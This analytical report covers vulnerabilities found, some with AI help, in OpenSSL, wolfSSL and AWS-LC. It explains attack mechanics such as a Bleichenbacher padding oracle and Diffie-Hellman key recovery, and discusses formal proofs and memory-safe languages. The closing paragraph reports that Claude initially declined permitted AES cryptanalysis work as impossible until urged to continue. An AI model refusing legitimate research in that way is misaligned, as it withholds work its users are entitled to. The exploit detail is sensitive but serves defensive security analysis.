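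wolfSSL's September release, 5.9.4, fixed 11 vulnerabilities: three rated High, four Medium and four Low. Ishikiriyama (2026) says in *wolfSSL 5.9.4 Release Blog* that the High-rated ones affect three optional features: explicitly trusted peer certificates, multiple revocation responses in one handshake, and raw public keys sent in place of certificates. In the announcement, wolfSSL again thanks Anthropic's open-source program, along with several security firms and individuals, but it does not say who found which flaw or whether they used AI. AI probably helped find some of the 11, but this evidence is not enough to attribute any of them to it.

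It is similarly unclear whether AI found the flaws that AISLE reported in wolfSSL. wolfSSL credits Luigino Camastra of AISLE with finding two Low-rated flaws in 2025, but the entries do not mention AI. One of the flaws was a variable-time comparison of a tag-like value, the same mistake that AISLE later found in AWS-LC. wolfSSL's *How AI Finds Vulnerabilities in Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) advertises a webinar by the two companies on AI-assisted findings in the library, but does not identify any flaws.

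### Code quality, search effort or attack surface?

| Library | Language | Size or origin | Attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | C | More than 3,400 source files | At least 21 CVEs since September 2025 |
| wolfSSL | C | About 2 million lines | At least 11 CVEs in 2026, plus three earlier flaws |
| AWS-LC | C | Based on BoringSSL and OpenSSL | Two CVEs and six other bugs |
| s2n-tls | C, with some Rust | Uses AWS-LC for cryptography | One advisory and four other bugs |

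The counts in this table can't be used to rank the libraries by quality, because each project decides for itself which bugs deserve a CVE. Amazon, whose libraries would rank first, assigned none to a bug that could read one byte past the end of a buffer in AWS-LC, while wolfSSL assigned CVE-2026-5772 to a one-byte over-read of its own. The two bugs may differ in how easily an attacker can reach them, but Amazon also assigned no CVE to a double free.

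Search effort explains much of the timing. wolfSSL's April release followed directly from Anthropic's search, not from a sudden decline in the code's quality. The number of CVEs fell from 32 in June to 11 in September, despite the longer interval. The first searches may have found the easy flaws, or people may have moved on to other targets. AISLE searched both OpenSSL and AWS-LC but has not published how long it spent on either, so its results for the two may not be comparable.

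Attack surface better explains where the flaws are. PKCS#7 is an old format with many optional parts, which gives programmers many chances to make mistakes. All three general-purpose libraries had a flaw in PKCS7_verify in 2026: OpenSSL freed memory that its caller still used, AWS-LC checked only one signer, and wolfSSL accepted messages with no signer (CVE-2026-55961, whose discovery no source attributes to AI).

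Offering several interfaces to the same operation creates more chances for mistakes. At least four of wolfSSL's 11 flaws are in its OpenSSL compatibility layer, which lets programs written for OpenSSL switch libraries. Three of those involve certificate checking, and for two of the three, wolfSSL says its native TLS code did the check correctly. AWS-LC's timing flaw also depended on which interface the caller used. The same developers had written both correct and flawed versions, so a library's overall code quality is a poor guide to whether its less-used parts are safe. The major exception is CVE-2026-5194, which was in wolfSSL's main certificate code.

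The age of code predicts little about whether it contains a flaw. CVE-2026-5194 had been present since version 3.12.0, while CVE-2026-11310 had existed only since 5.8.4. The programming language affects the kind of flaw more than whether there is one. The bugs in s2n-tls's Rust code and in CIRCL, which is written in Go, include no ordinary buffer overflows.

Chai offers the best evidence that quality still matters. All the certificate libraries received the same inputs, so unequal effort cannot explain why wolfSSL accepted certificate chains that the others rejected. But this comparison covers only certificate checking. A wider test would give one agent the same budget on each library and have the same people judge all its reports.

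## Which kinds of flaw do AI tools find, and which do they miss?

AI tools have found every major kind of flaw across cryptographic libraries, including buffer overflows, acceptance of forged certificates and timing leaks. In OpenSSL, 17 of the 21 flaws that sources attribute to AI are memory errors or simple crashes. That could mean the tools are best at finding those kinds, but the mix would be quite different if AI also found the seven flaws that Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported in April 2026.

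### OpenSSL's flaws by class

OpenSSL published at least 77 CVEs from January 2025 to 17 November 2026. The last column of this table adds 12 flaws to the 21 attributed to AI. The credits for those 12 link a finder to an AI company but do not attribute the discovery to AI.

| Class | What goes wrong | All | Attributed to AI | With the 12 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads or writes memory that it should not | 31 | 12 | 15 |
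| Missing-value crash | The program uses an optional value without checking that it is there | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| Resource exhaustion | An attacker cheaply uses up memory, processor time or bandwidth | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Cryptographic logic | The code breaks a security property without a memory error | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Certificate trust | The program trusts a key or certificate that it should reject | 3 | 0 | 1 |
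| Timing | Running time or memory access depends on a secret | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 77 | 21 | 33 |

The total includes a September flaw that affects only version 4.0. According to OpenSSL's description, reproduced in cve.yack.one's *Openssl*, if several threads used a certificate for the first time at the same moment, one could free cached data that another was still reading.

Some flaws fit more than one class. The table counts a flaw under memory safety if the program uses memory that it should not, whatever else the flaw allows. CVE-2026-95692, for example, lets an attacker get a message accepted under a different nonce, but it also makes the program read past the end of a buffer. Two flaws that could send leftover memory to another computer also count as memory errors.

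In four other cases, OpenSSL received a value of the wrong type and treated it as a pointer. These count as memory errors because the value was present but wrong, although OpenSSL labels one, CVE-2026-63076, as a missing-pointer error. Moving all four to the missing-value class would lower the memory count from 31 to 27, and the number found by AI tools from 12 to 9. The two classes would still total 42.

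Two flaws fit no class well. CVE-2026-75806 lets anyone end a DTLS connection with one short packet. It counts as a logic flaw because the code should have discarded the packet as unauthenticated. CVE-2026-35191 can make a server send too much traffic to a third party, so it counts as resource exhaustion.

OpenSSL published 11 flaws between 15 January 2024 and 22 May 2025, before AISLE's first findings appeared. Four were memory errors, three exhausted resources, two concerned certificate trust, one was a missing-value crash and one was a timing leak. AI is known to have helped find only one of them, the binary-field flaw that Google's machine-written target exposed. Memory errors and crashes made up 5 of these 11 flaws, compared with 17 of the 21 attributed to AI since. The earlier sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, but it suggests that AI-attributed flaws are more often memory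 errors than earlier discoveries were.

Gaynor's seven flaws could change that conclusion. Six are logic flaws and one concerns certificate trust, and they are the only flaws of those two classes in the June 2026 release. If AI found all seven, logic and trust flaws would make up 9 of 28 AI findings (32%) instead of 2 of 21 (10%).

No source establishes whether Gaynor used AI, but results from other libraries are better evidence of what the tools can do. Seven of the nine wolfSSL flaws attributed to Claude in April were logic flaws, and none of the seven bugs in CIRCL was a memory error. AI tools can clearly find logic flaws, so the small share of such flaws in OpenSSL probably reflects where and how AISLE searched more than what the tools can find.

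### Mistakes in authenticated encryption

AISLE's system found CVE-2025-69418 in OpenSSL's code for AES-OCB. On processors with hardware support for AES, a fast routine encrypts the complete 16-byte blocks, and other code handles the remainder. The fast routine did not advance the pointers that marked the current position in the message.

With a 37-byte message, the fast routine encrypted the first 32 bytes. The other code then went back to bytes 1 to 5 instead of processing bytes 33 to 37, so the last five bytes could be sent unencrypted. The tag did not cover them either, so an attacker could change them without detection. Most applications were safe because they use the EVP interface, which passes complete blocks and the remainder in separate calls.

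The ignored-nonce flaw described earlier, CVE-2026-45445, was in the same cipher mode, and Gaynor reported it in April 2026. It affected only EVP_Cipher, a function that OpenSSL's documentation advises against using. The usual series of EVP calls was unaffected because it passed the nonce to the OCB code before encrypting.

The tag could also fail. OCB keeps a running checksum of the plaintext and computes the tag from it. If the application encrypted with EVP_Cipher and then requested the tag in the usual way, OpenSSL set the nonce only at that point, which cleared the checksum. The tag then depended only on the key and the nonce. An attacker who captured one message could attach its tag to any other ciphertext under the same nonce, and the receiver would accept the forged message.

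A test that encrypts a message and then decrypts it would probably have passed, because encryption and decryption ignored the nonce in the same way. Encrypting one message through both interfaces and comparing the results would have exposed the mistake.

CVE-2026-45446 is the forgery described earlier, in which OpenSSL accepted an empty message with a tag of sixteen zero bytes. In AES-GCM-SIV, the forgery works with a single attempt. The related mode AES-SIV had the same mistake, but there the attack works only if the application reuses its decryption state without setting the key again. OpenSSL's own protocols use neither mode. The flaw threatens only applications that have built their own protocol and skip the decryption step when no ciphertext arrives.

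Other people later found similar flaws in nearby code. Billy Brumley reported CVE-2026-75803 on 19 July, according to Mráz. When the ciphertext was empty, EVP_Cipher could report success for AES-OCB and ChaCha20-Poly1305 without checking the tag. One of Gaynor's reports had involved the same function, and another had involved an empty message. In November OpenSSL fixed CVE-2026-88823, which affected applications that supplied additional data to AES-GCM-SIV in several pieces. If one piece was empty, the tag no longer covered the pieces before it.

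Both flaws were already in the code when Gaynor reported his, so finding one mistake in a function, with or without AI, evidently does not mean that the code around it is correct.

The CVE counts also omit some of these mistakes. Release notes in Adaptiva's *1000001819 patch for openssl x86 exe* list a fix, with no CVE number, for AES-SIV code that could return a stale success result after authentication had failed.

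### A decryption oracle with several recipients

CVE-2026-42768 allows an attack that Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998. PKCS#1 v1.5, an old way of encrypting with RSA, puts padding in front of the secret, and the padded number must begin with the bytes 0 and 2. An attacker who can learn whether ciphertexts decrypt to valid padding can use the answers to decrypt a message without the private key.

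Suppose the public key is (n, e) and the attacker has intercepted c = mᵉ mod n. The attacker picks a number s and submits

c′ = c · sᵉ mod n

which decrypts to m·s mod n. If the victim's program accepts the padding, m·s mod n begins with 0 and 2, so it lies in a known, narrow range. Each accepted value of s rules out more candidates for m, until only one is left. The word "oracle" here means the program that gives these answers away, unlike the oracle in testing.

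A CMS message for several people carries a separately encrypted copy of the message key for each of them. If an application did not specify which certificate was its own, OpenSSL tried every copy, even after one had succeeded. An attacker could put a genuine key in the first copy and a test ciphertext in the second. The attacker could then learn from the application's error code whether the test ciphertext had valid padding.

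A variant also affected applications that did supply a certificate. If the certificate matched none of the recipients, OpenSSL substituted a random key. An attacker who could see both the error code and the decrypted output could again tell valid padding from invalid.

OpenSSL already had a defence called implicit rejection, which returns a made-up key instead of an error when the padding is bad. The key is always the same for a given ciphertext and private key, so repeating the test reveals nothing. The CMS code had explicitly turned this defence off, and the fix turns it on. Versions 3.0, 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 never had it. OpenSSL considers a proper fix for them infeasible because it would change how RSA decryption behaves, so they remain vulnerable to variants of the attack.

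Finding CVE-2026-34182, another flaw in the same format, does not take such a series of questions. A CMS message specifies its own cipher, and OpenSSL did not check that the cipher suited a message with an authentication tag. An attacker could capture a message encrypted with AES-GCM, relabel it as AES-OFB, which has no tag, and replace the ciphertext while leaving the encrypted key untouched. OpenSSL could then decrypt the forgery and report success. The first of the four reports of this flaw came a month before Gaynor's.

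### A root certificate with no real check

Organizations occasionally replace the root certificate on which trust in all their other certificates depends. The certificate-management protocol CMP has a message for this that includes the new root certificate signed with the old root's key, so that software that trusts the old root can verify the new one.

In CVE-2026-42769, a typo made OpenSSL put the new certificate where the old root belonged in the certificate chain it was checking. The signature check therefore didn't establish that the old root had signed the new certificate, and other code compared only the issuer's name and the algorithm identifiers. An attacker could create a new key pair, sign a certificate with it, and have the client accept that certificate as its new root.

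OpenSSL rated the flaw Low because the attacker first needs credentials that let the message pass CMP's own protection, such as those of a registration authority, which checks certificate applications but should not be able to replace the root certificate. A test with a genuine update would have passed both before and after the fix, so only a test with a forged update would have revealed the flaw.

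### Recovering a key from its remainders

In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, both sides know a large prime p and a base g. One side has a private number x, receives a number Y from the other side, and computes the shared secret Yˣ mod p.

This is safe only if Y is one of the powers of g. The receiver can check this by testing whether Y^q = 1 mod p, where q is the order of g, the smallest positive exponent for which g^q = 1 mod p. In CVE-2026-42770, OpenSSL did this check but took q from the other side's key. It compared that key's p and g with its own values, but not q.

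A small example shows why this matters. Let p = 31 and g = 2. Since 2⁵ = 32 ≡ 1 (mod 31), g has order q = 5. Let the victim's private key be x = 4. The attacker sends two values that are not powers of 2 modulo 31, each with a forged q. All results are modulo 31.

| Value sent | Check with the true q = 5 | Check with the forged q | Shared secret | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5⁵ = 25, so it fails | q = 3: 5³ = 1, so it passes | 5⁴ = 5 | x leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 |
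| 30 | 30⁵ = 30, so it fails | q = 2: 30² = 1, so it passes | 30⁴ = 1 | x is even |

The powers of 5 repeat in the cycle 1, 5, 25. If the shared secret is 5, then x must be 1, 4, 7 or another number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. The attacker does not see the secret directly, but can find it by trying all three possible values on a message that the victim protected with it.

The two remainders together give x = 4 mod 6. Private keys in this example run only from 1 to 4, so x must be 4.

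With real keys, the attacker repeats this for each small prime factor of (p − 1)/q and combines the remainders in the same way. The attack works only if the victim uses the same private key many times and (p − 1)/q has enough small factors. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low and expects such conditions mainly in CMP systems with long-lived keys and in custom software for companies or governments.

### Resource exhaustion in QUIC

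Nine of the 15 resource-exhaustion flaws are in QUIC, and no source credits AI with finding any of them. A QUIC program has to store much of what it sends until the other side acknowledges it, and an attacker can exploit several of the flaws by never sending the acknowledgement.

CVE-2026-34183 involves PATH_CHALLENGE frames, short messages that test whether a network path works. OpenSSL kept its reply to each one until the sender confirmed receipt, so an attacker could make replies accumulate by sending challenges indefinitely and never confirming receipt. In CVE-2026-63075, OpenSSL similarly kept records of its own acknowledgements, which the other side does not have to acknowledge.

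| Flaw | What the attacker does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-84784 | Announces new connection identifiers and withholds acknowledgements | OpenSSL holds about 400 megabytes |
| CVE-2026-75804 | Fills up to 200 streams at once | OpenSSL accepts about 100 megabytes, although its limit for a connection is 768 kilobytes |
| CVE-2026-54873 | Sends small pieces of data inside larger packets | OpenSSL keeps each whole packet for as long as the attacker likes |
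| CVE-2026-42772 | Sends pieces of a stream out of order | OpenSSL searches an ever longer list for each piece |

The 100 megabytes in the second row come from 200 streams of 512 kilobytes each. OpenSSL enforced the limit on each stream but not the one on the whole connection. In the last row, the work grows with the square of the number of pieces. If each new piece requires a search through all the earlier ones, 10,000 pieces need about 50 million steps.

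CVE-2026-35191 is a counting mistake in OpenSSL's QUIC code. QUIC lets a server send an unverified address at most three times as much data as it has received from there, to keep servers from flooding people who never contacted them. One datagram can hold several QUIC packets, and OpenSSL counted the whole datagram once for each packet. A 1,200-byte datagram with four packets would count as 4,800 bytes, so the server could send 14,400 bytes instead of 3,600. The bug affects only servers that have turned off address validation.

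Ordinary fuzzing can find some flaws of this class, but it tends to miss slow memory growth. OSS-Fuzz found two such flaws in the 2024 baseline, both of which made OpenSSL spend too long checking an oversized key.

Agents should have less trouble with memory growth, because the source code shows when OpenSSL frees each object. Sources attribute only one flaw of this class to AI: CVE-2025-66199, in which a compressed certificate made OpenSSL reserve up to about 22 megabytes before it checked the size limit. The lack of AI credits in QUIC may also reflect incomplete records. Bhabani Sankar Das and researchers at Trail of Bits share in the credits for seven of the nine flaws, and those credits don't show whether the finders used AI.

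### Timing leaks

Timing flaws in signature code are dangerous because they can leak information about k, the fresh secret number used in each signature. In ECDSA, with hash e, private key d and signature (r, s), the signer computes s = (e + r·d)/k modulo n. Anyone who learned k could compute the private key as d = (s·k − e)/r modulo n. Timing reveals only a little information about k, but lattice methods can combine leaks from many signatures to recover d.

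The timing differences that leak secrets can be very small. In CVE-2024-13176, which two Red Hat researchers found, the difference was about 300 nanoseconds and appeared only when one part of a secret number was zero. An agent can notice suspicious code by reading it, but confirming a leak takes careful measurement on the right processor.

Sources credit AI with finding only one of the five timing leaks since January 2025, CVE-2025-9231. AISLE reported it in the SM2 code for 64-bit ARM processors. SM2 is a signature algorithm used in Chinese commercial cryptography. OpenSSL fixed three more timing leaks in September 2026.

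| Flaw | What leaks | Credited finder |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-54872 | The general-purpose elliptic-curve code prepares a secret number in variable time | None |
| CVE-2026-54875 | SM2 code for ARM64 and RISC-V chooses branches and table entries according to secret bits | Abhinav Agarwal and Feng Xue |
| CVE-2026-77696 | SM2 signing uses variable-time arithmetic on secrets, on every processor | Vladimir Tokarev |

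OpenSSL does not say how the three flaws were found. *OpenSSL ARM64 SM2 scalar multiplication timing side-channel (no CVE)* (Agarwal, 2026) covers one of them and says that Agarwal sent the project correlation data, four independent demonstrations and negative controls. This shows how he confirmed the leak, but not whether he first noticed it with a model, with a measuring tool or through his own reading.

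OpenSSL initially declined to give Agarwal's finding a CVE. He reported the leak on 2 May, and four days later the project told him it would handle it as an ordinary bug and asked him to open a public issue. Xue reported the same leak on 6 June, and OpenSSL published a CVE for it in September. OpenSSL's security policy also excludes attacks from the same physical machine, so the number of timing CVEs is a poor guide to the number of timing leaks.

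The SM2 code also provides an example of a miss. On 64-bit ARM, SM2 signing in OpenSSL 3.5.0 had at least three timing leaks, and AISLE's report led to the repair of one, in modular inversion. Another was in the scalar multiplication loop in the same file, which the fix did not change, as Agarwal points out. A third was the variable-time arithmetic that Tokarev reported.

### Rare inputs and unusual sequences

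None of the 77 flaws is an arithmetic error that makes a primitive return a wrong answer for a few rare inputs. Such errors can occur because a computer stores a large number as a row of 64-bit words and must carry from one word to the next, as in addition by hand. Code that omits a carry may fail only when one word has a particular value. If the error affected one random input in 2⁶⁴, testing a billion random inputs per second would take about 585 years on average to find it.

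There are three possible reasons why OpenSSL's record contains no such error:

- **Not present:** the errors may not exist, which only a proof or an exhaustive test could establish.
- **Not looked for:** the tools may have concentrated on parsers and protocols. Search logs could show this, but AISLE's announcements do not include any.
- **Not found:** the tools may have examined the arithmetic and missed a mistake. Planting known errors in a copy of the library would show how often this happens.

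AI tools can find arithmetic bugs, as they did with the rounding error in CIRCL's threshold RSA. That bug was much easier to trigger, however, because it only required a large enough group of signers.

OpenSSL's record does include errors that depend on the order of events. The High-rated DTLS flaw occurs only if a timer goes off while a message is half sent. In CVE-2026-95691, a QUIC server sends the same handshake data twice, and the client frees the first copy while its TLS code is still reading it. CVE-2026-124709 occurs only if the client resets a stream before the server has sent its rejection.

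None of the 21 flaws attributed to AI depends on message order in this way. A single malformed file or message can trigger many of them, and such an input is easier to build and test. To find a state error, a searcher must track the state of both sides of the connection and consider sequences that no normal program produces. The state errors were there to be found, since somebody found them, but the public record does not show whether AISLE's system looked for this kind of error and missed it or did not look.

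### Measuring what the tools miss

Later discoveries give a rough measure of what an earlier search missed. By 27 January 2026, OpenSSL had published 15 flaws that AISLE's system found. It has since published at least 59 more. Of these, 57 were already in version 3.5.0 or 3.6.0, both released before the January fixes. At least 72 flaws were therefore available to find, and the 15 are about a fifth of them.

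| Class | AISLE's findings published by January 2026 | Older flaws published later | AISLE's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Missing-value crash | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Resource exhaustion | 1 | 14 | 7% |
| Cryptographic logic | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Certificate trust | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Timing | 1 | 3 | 25% |

These shares overstate how complete the search was, because people will probably find more old flaws. They may also understate what the system could do, because AISLE may have searched only part of the library, and some of the five flaws credited to it in April may already have been waiting for a release. Even if all five were, its share would rise only to 20 of 72, or 28%. Apart from the single trust flaw, resource exhaustion has the lowest share, but the numbers are small, so chance could explain some of the differences.

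A controlled test avoids these problems because the tester knows in advance which bugs are there. In Anthropic's test on 21 old logic bugs, Claude Mythos 5.2 had the best result without hints, finding 15 of them. If the 21 were a random sample of similar bugs, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 50% to 86%.

The true miss rate could be higher than the measured one. The grader checked only the results, and according to Pogorelec, the researchers assumed that a model that produced a successful input had understood the broken rule. But a model could occasionally succeed by luck, since each run allowed so many inputs, or because it had memorized the bug in training.

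None of those 21 bugs came from a cryptographic library, and the comparison of coding agents on wolfSSL used only two flaws. A better test could use OpenSSL 3.5.0, which contains at least 53 flaws that became public after January 2026. Testers could give that version to models whose training data ended before then, record which files each model examined, and count the misses in each class of flaw.

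## Which of these flaws would a proof have excluded?

A machine-checked proof would have excluded a flaw only if the proof covered the faulty code and established the property that the flaw broke. Proofs now cover code that runs on billions of devices, but nearly all of that code is in the lowest layer of a library. Most of the flaws published since 2025 are in higher layers.

### Proofs in production code

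HACL* is a collection of ciphers, hash functions and elliptic-curve code written in F*, a programming language designed for proofs. A compiler turns it into C, which other projects copy into their software. Firefox has included HACL* code since 2017, and the Linux kernel and Python use parts of it. Its proofs establish memory safety, functional correctness and secret independence.

fiat-crypto, from MIT, generates code for arithmetic modulo a large prime, which most elliptic-curve cryptography needs. Its proofs guarantee that the generated code computes the right remainder for every input within stated bounds. BoringSSL, and therefore Chrome and Android, uses this code for Curve25519, a common curve for key exchange, and in some builds for P-256, a common curve for signatures. The proofs stop at the arithmetic. They do not cover the code that combines these operations into a signature or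 checks that the numbers in a signature are in range.

Amazon maintains proofs for parts of AWS-LC. The proofs for older algorithms such as SHA-2 and AES-GCM show that the code matches a mathematical specification, in some cases only for particular input lengths. Newer proofs cover ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for post-quantum key exchange and signatures. Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum computers. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* (Kostic and Chapman, 2026) gives the number of proofs for each.

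| Part of the code | Properties covered | ML-KEM proofs | ML-DSA proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Memory safety and type safety | 191 | 193 |
| Assembly | Functional correctness, memory safety and constant running time | 36 | 27 |

Amazon checks the C code with a bounded model checker, which turns a function into a logical formula and searches for any permitted input that would break a memory rule. Amazon checks the assembly with HOL Light, a proof assistant, using a formal model of what each processor instruction does.

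The 384 proofs about the C code do not show that it computes the right answer. They could all hold even if the code called two correct assembly routines in the wrong order. Ordinary tests would usually catch such a gross mistake, but they could miss one that depends on a rare input. Kostic and Chapman list three questions to ask of any such proof: whether the specification matches the requirements, whether the formal model matches the real system, and whether the proof tools are sound.

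AI is making these proofs easier to write. Amazon's engineers wrote all the HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM by hand. For ML-DSA, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ML-KEM code, its proof and the corresponding ML-DSA code, and asked for the missing proof. Over two weeks, Claude drafted a proof for the number theoretic transform, a fast way to multiply polynomials, and an engineer corrected it with Claude's help.

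The next proof covered rejection sampling, which draws random values and discards those that are out of range. In ML-KEM, 150 lines of this code had needed 2,800 lines of proof. Claude could now run HOL Light itself, and the proof for the ML-DSA version took a week, with the engineer still guiding Claude. Both cases started from a similar finished proof, so they are little evidence of how long a proof from scratch would take.

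Proofs cover only a small share of a typical library. They probably cover a few per cent of BoringSSL, where fiat-crypto code makes up several thousand of the library's several hundred thousand lines. The share is probably larger in AWS-LC, which has much more proved assembly. Line counts are a crude measure, though, because assembly can take thousands of lines to do what a short loop does in C. They also understate the importance of the proved code, which does some of the most sensitive work in setting up a connection. OpenSSL does not publish machine-checked proofs for its own code.

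### What it would have taken to exclude nine flaws

The flaws in this table are all from OpenSSL except CVE-2026-11310, which is from wolfSSL. They cover different kinds of mistake, so the number of rows for each kind does not reflect how common it is.

| Flaw | What would have excluded it | Would a memory-safe language alone have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-15467: an overlong nonce overflows a stack buffer | Memory safety | Yes |
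| CVE-2026-75805: a missing name crashes a certificate-management client | Memory safety, including a check for missing values | Usually in Rust; in Go the program would still crash |
| CVE-2026-84782: DTLS resends a message from the wrong position | Memory safety for reads past the buffer, and a protocol specification for leftover bytes inside it | Partly |
| CVE-2025-69418: the end of an AES-OCB message stays unencrypted | Functional correctness | No |
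| CVE-2026-88823: an empty piece of additional data cancels the pieces before it | A specification of the interface | No |
| CVE-2026-54872: signing time depends on a secret number | Secret independence | No |
| CVE-2026-11310: a rejected intermediate certificate stays trusted | A specification of certificate checking | No |
| CVE-2026-107496: encrypting to a malformed certificate never finishes | A proof that the code terminates | No |
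| CVE-2026-42772: out-of-order QUIC data uses up processor time | A bound on running time | No |

**Interfaces.** To exclude CVE-2026-88823, a specification needs a simple rule for additional data that arrives in several pieces, where ‖ joins two strings:

add(a), then add(b) = add(a ‖ b)

When a program passes data to a cryptographic library over several calls, a call that adds an empty piece should change nothing. OpenSSL explains that its AES-GCM-SIV code treated an empty piece as a reset. A proof about the function that computes a tag from complete data would not have excluded this flaw, because the mistake was in how successive calls built up the data.

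CVE-2026-54872 is a timing leak in OpenSSL's elliptic-curve code. The code gives a secret number k a fixed length by adding n, the order of the curve's base point G. This does not change the product k·G, because n·G is the curve's zero point, but the time the addition took depended slightly on k. The leak is largest on curves such as brainpoolP384r1, whose order fills a whole number of machine words, probably because the sum sometimes needs an extra word. The common NIST curves P-256, P-384 and P-521 were safe because OpenSSL has separate constant-time code for them.

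A specification for certificate checking has to require that the function accept a certificate only if a chain of valid signatures connects it to an issuer that the application trusted before the call. If the rule used the more natural wording "a trusted issuer", the faulty wolfSSL code could have satisfied it, because the code had added the attacker's intermediate to its set of trusted issuers. A full specification would also have to settle many cases that the certificate standard leaves open, such as the ambiguities that Chai found.

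Many correctness proofs establish only that the answer is right if the code terminates. In CVE-2026-107496, OpenSSL picked a random number below the order n of a curve group and tried again whenever it got zero. A malformed certificate could declare n = 1, which left zero as the only choice. Trying to prove that this loop terminates would have revealed the need for the condition n > 1. OpenSSL's fix makes key generation fail when no valid number exists.

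Resource exhaustion needs two kinds of property. The QUIC standard limits how much data a computer may send over a whole connection. If rᵢ is the amount received on stream i and L is the connection limit, the receiver must enforce

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ ≤ L

In CVE-2026-75804, OpenSSL did not enforce a limit set by the QUIC standard, so a proof that it followed the standard would have excluded the flaw. The same proof would not have excluded CVE-2026-42772, in which the attacker sends only valid data within the limits and OpenSSL reassembles it correctly but too slowly. Only a separate proof bounding the number of steps would have excluded that flaw.

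### How far a memory-safe language would go

A language such as Rust or Go checks buffer bounds and stops a program from using freed memory, without anyone writing a proof. Such a language could have prevented or limited up to 42 of the 77 OpenSSL flaws published since January 2025 (55%), counting memory errors and missing-value crashes. Among the 21 flaws that sources attribute to AI, it could have prevented or limited up to 17 (81%).

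These are upper limits. A bounds check often turns an overflow into a crash, which is much better than letting an attacker run code but can still take down a server. Rust programs also often call C libraries, and some of the bugs AISLE found in s2n-tls were at the interface between the two languages.

The proofs now common for cryptographic primitives would help with the timing leaks and some of the logic flaws among the other 35. They would do little to prevent resource exhaustion, the largest group, because they normally don't limit how much memory a connection may use. For a project with limited money, rewriting a parser in a memory-safe language would probably prevent more CVEs than proving another cipher correct.

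However, that comparison counts every flaw equally. A wrong carry in a widely used elliptic-curve routine might expose private keys even if it is absent from a year's CVEs. Proofs are most useful for such errors, which testing is unlikely to find.

### Where the flaws are relative to the FIPS module

OpenSSL's FIPS module holds algorithms rather than parsers or protocols, so whether a flaw affects the module roughly indicates whether the flaw is in a primitive. OpenSSL's list for version 3.5 has 21 flaws published between 29 September and 17 November 2026, and none of them affects a FIPS module.

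| Why the module is unaffected | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The flaw is in a parser or protocol outside the module | 15 |
| The flaw is in an algorithm or curve that the module does not offer | 5 |
| The module rejects the malformed input before it reaches the faulty code | 1 |

Of the 15 flaws outside the module, eight are in QUIC.

At least three of the more than 70 flaws published in 2026 do affect some version of the module:

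- **CVE-2026-31790** is in RSASVE, a way to send someone a fresh secret encrypted with their RSA key. The encryption function returns −1 if it fails, but the calling code treated any value other than zero as success. If an attacker supplied an invalid public key, the application could send back whatever was already in its output buffer.
- **CVE-2026-42770** is the faulty Diffie–Hellman key check described earlier.
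- **CVE-2026-28386** is the read of up to 15 bytes too many in AES-CFB on certain processors. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, reproduces OpenSSL's statement that the module in version 3.6 is affected.

OpenSSL rated CVE-2026-31790 Moderate and the other two Low. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits CVE-2026-28386 to two AISLE researchers and Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, so an AI tool may well have found a flaw inside the module.

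The three flaws involve a return value, a check on a key and a memory access in processor-specific code, rather than the core arithmetic. A functional-correctness proof would have excluded CVE-2026-31790 if it required the function to report success only after producing a valid ciphertext. Such a proof would have excluded CVE-2026-42770 only if the specification stated which q the check must use. A proof of memory safety would have excluded CVE-2026-28386, and Amazon's assembly proofs cover that property for similar low-level code.

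The primitives are probably safer than the parsers. Primitives have narrow interfaces, short specifications and published test values, and cryptographers have studied them for decades. A certificate parser has to handle complicated data that an attacker controls.

But the FIPS figures exaggerate the difference. None of the 21 recent flaws affects the module, yet six of them, nearly 30%, involve cryptographic algorithms. Five are in primitives or cipher modes that the module happens not to include (two in AES-GCM-SIV, two in SM2 and one in the general elliptic-curve code), and the sixth involves elliptic-curve key generation. The number of flaws also depends on how much code is on each side of the module's boundary and how hard people searched it, and neither is public.

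FIPS validation does not involve proofs, so the module's record is not evidence that they work. A fair test would compare proved and unproved code that does the same job, searched by the same people using the same tools.

### When the algorithm itself is weak

Every implementation proof assumes that an attacker cannot break the specified algorithm. Cryptographers trust ciphers such as AES mainly because many people have tried and failed to break them, and researchers now use AI systems in those attempts too.

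*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. The first is on HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. HAWK is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its public key describes a rotated version of a known lattice, and anyone who worked out the rotation could forge signatures.

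Earlier researchers had proved that an unusual symmetry of the lattice would make it easier to recover a private key, if an attacker could find one efficiently. They did not know whether HAWK's lattice had a usable symmetry, and Mythos found one. For HAWK-256, a small version, this cut the expected work of recovering the key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which removes much of its appeal.

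The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Its supervisor knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on organizing the work. One AI agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

AES-128 scrambles each block in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. Mythos improved an attack on seven rounds that stores a huge table of intermediate values and looks for matches. The earlier attack had to try 256 values at one stage. Mythos found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker can skip that guess. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but with other improvements the attack became 200 to 800 times faster overall.

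The attack is still impractical. It requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ blocks chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion blocks per second. It does not work on the full ten rounds.

Claude at first declined to look for a better AES attack because it considered one impossible. Anthropic's researcher told it to look for new ideas and later sent three short messages urging it not to settle for easier targets. The discovery took about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

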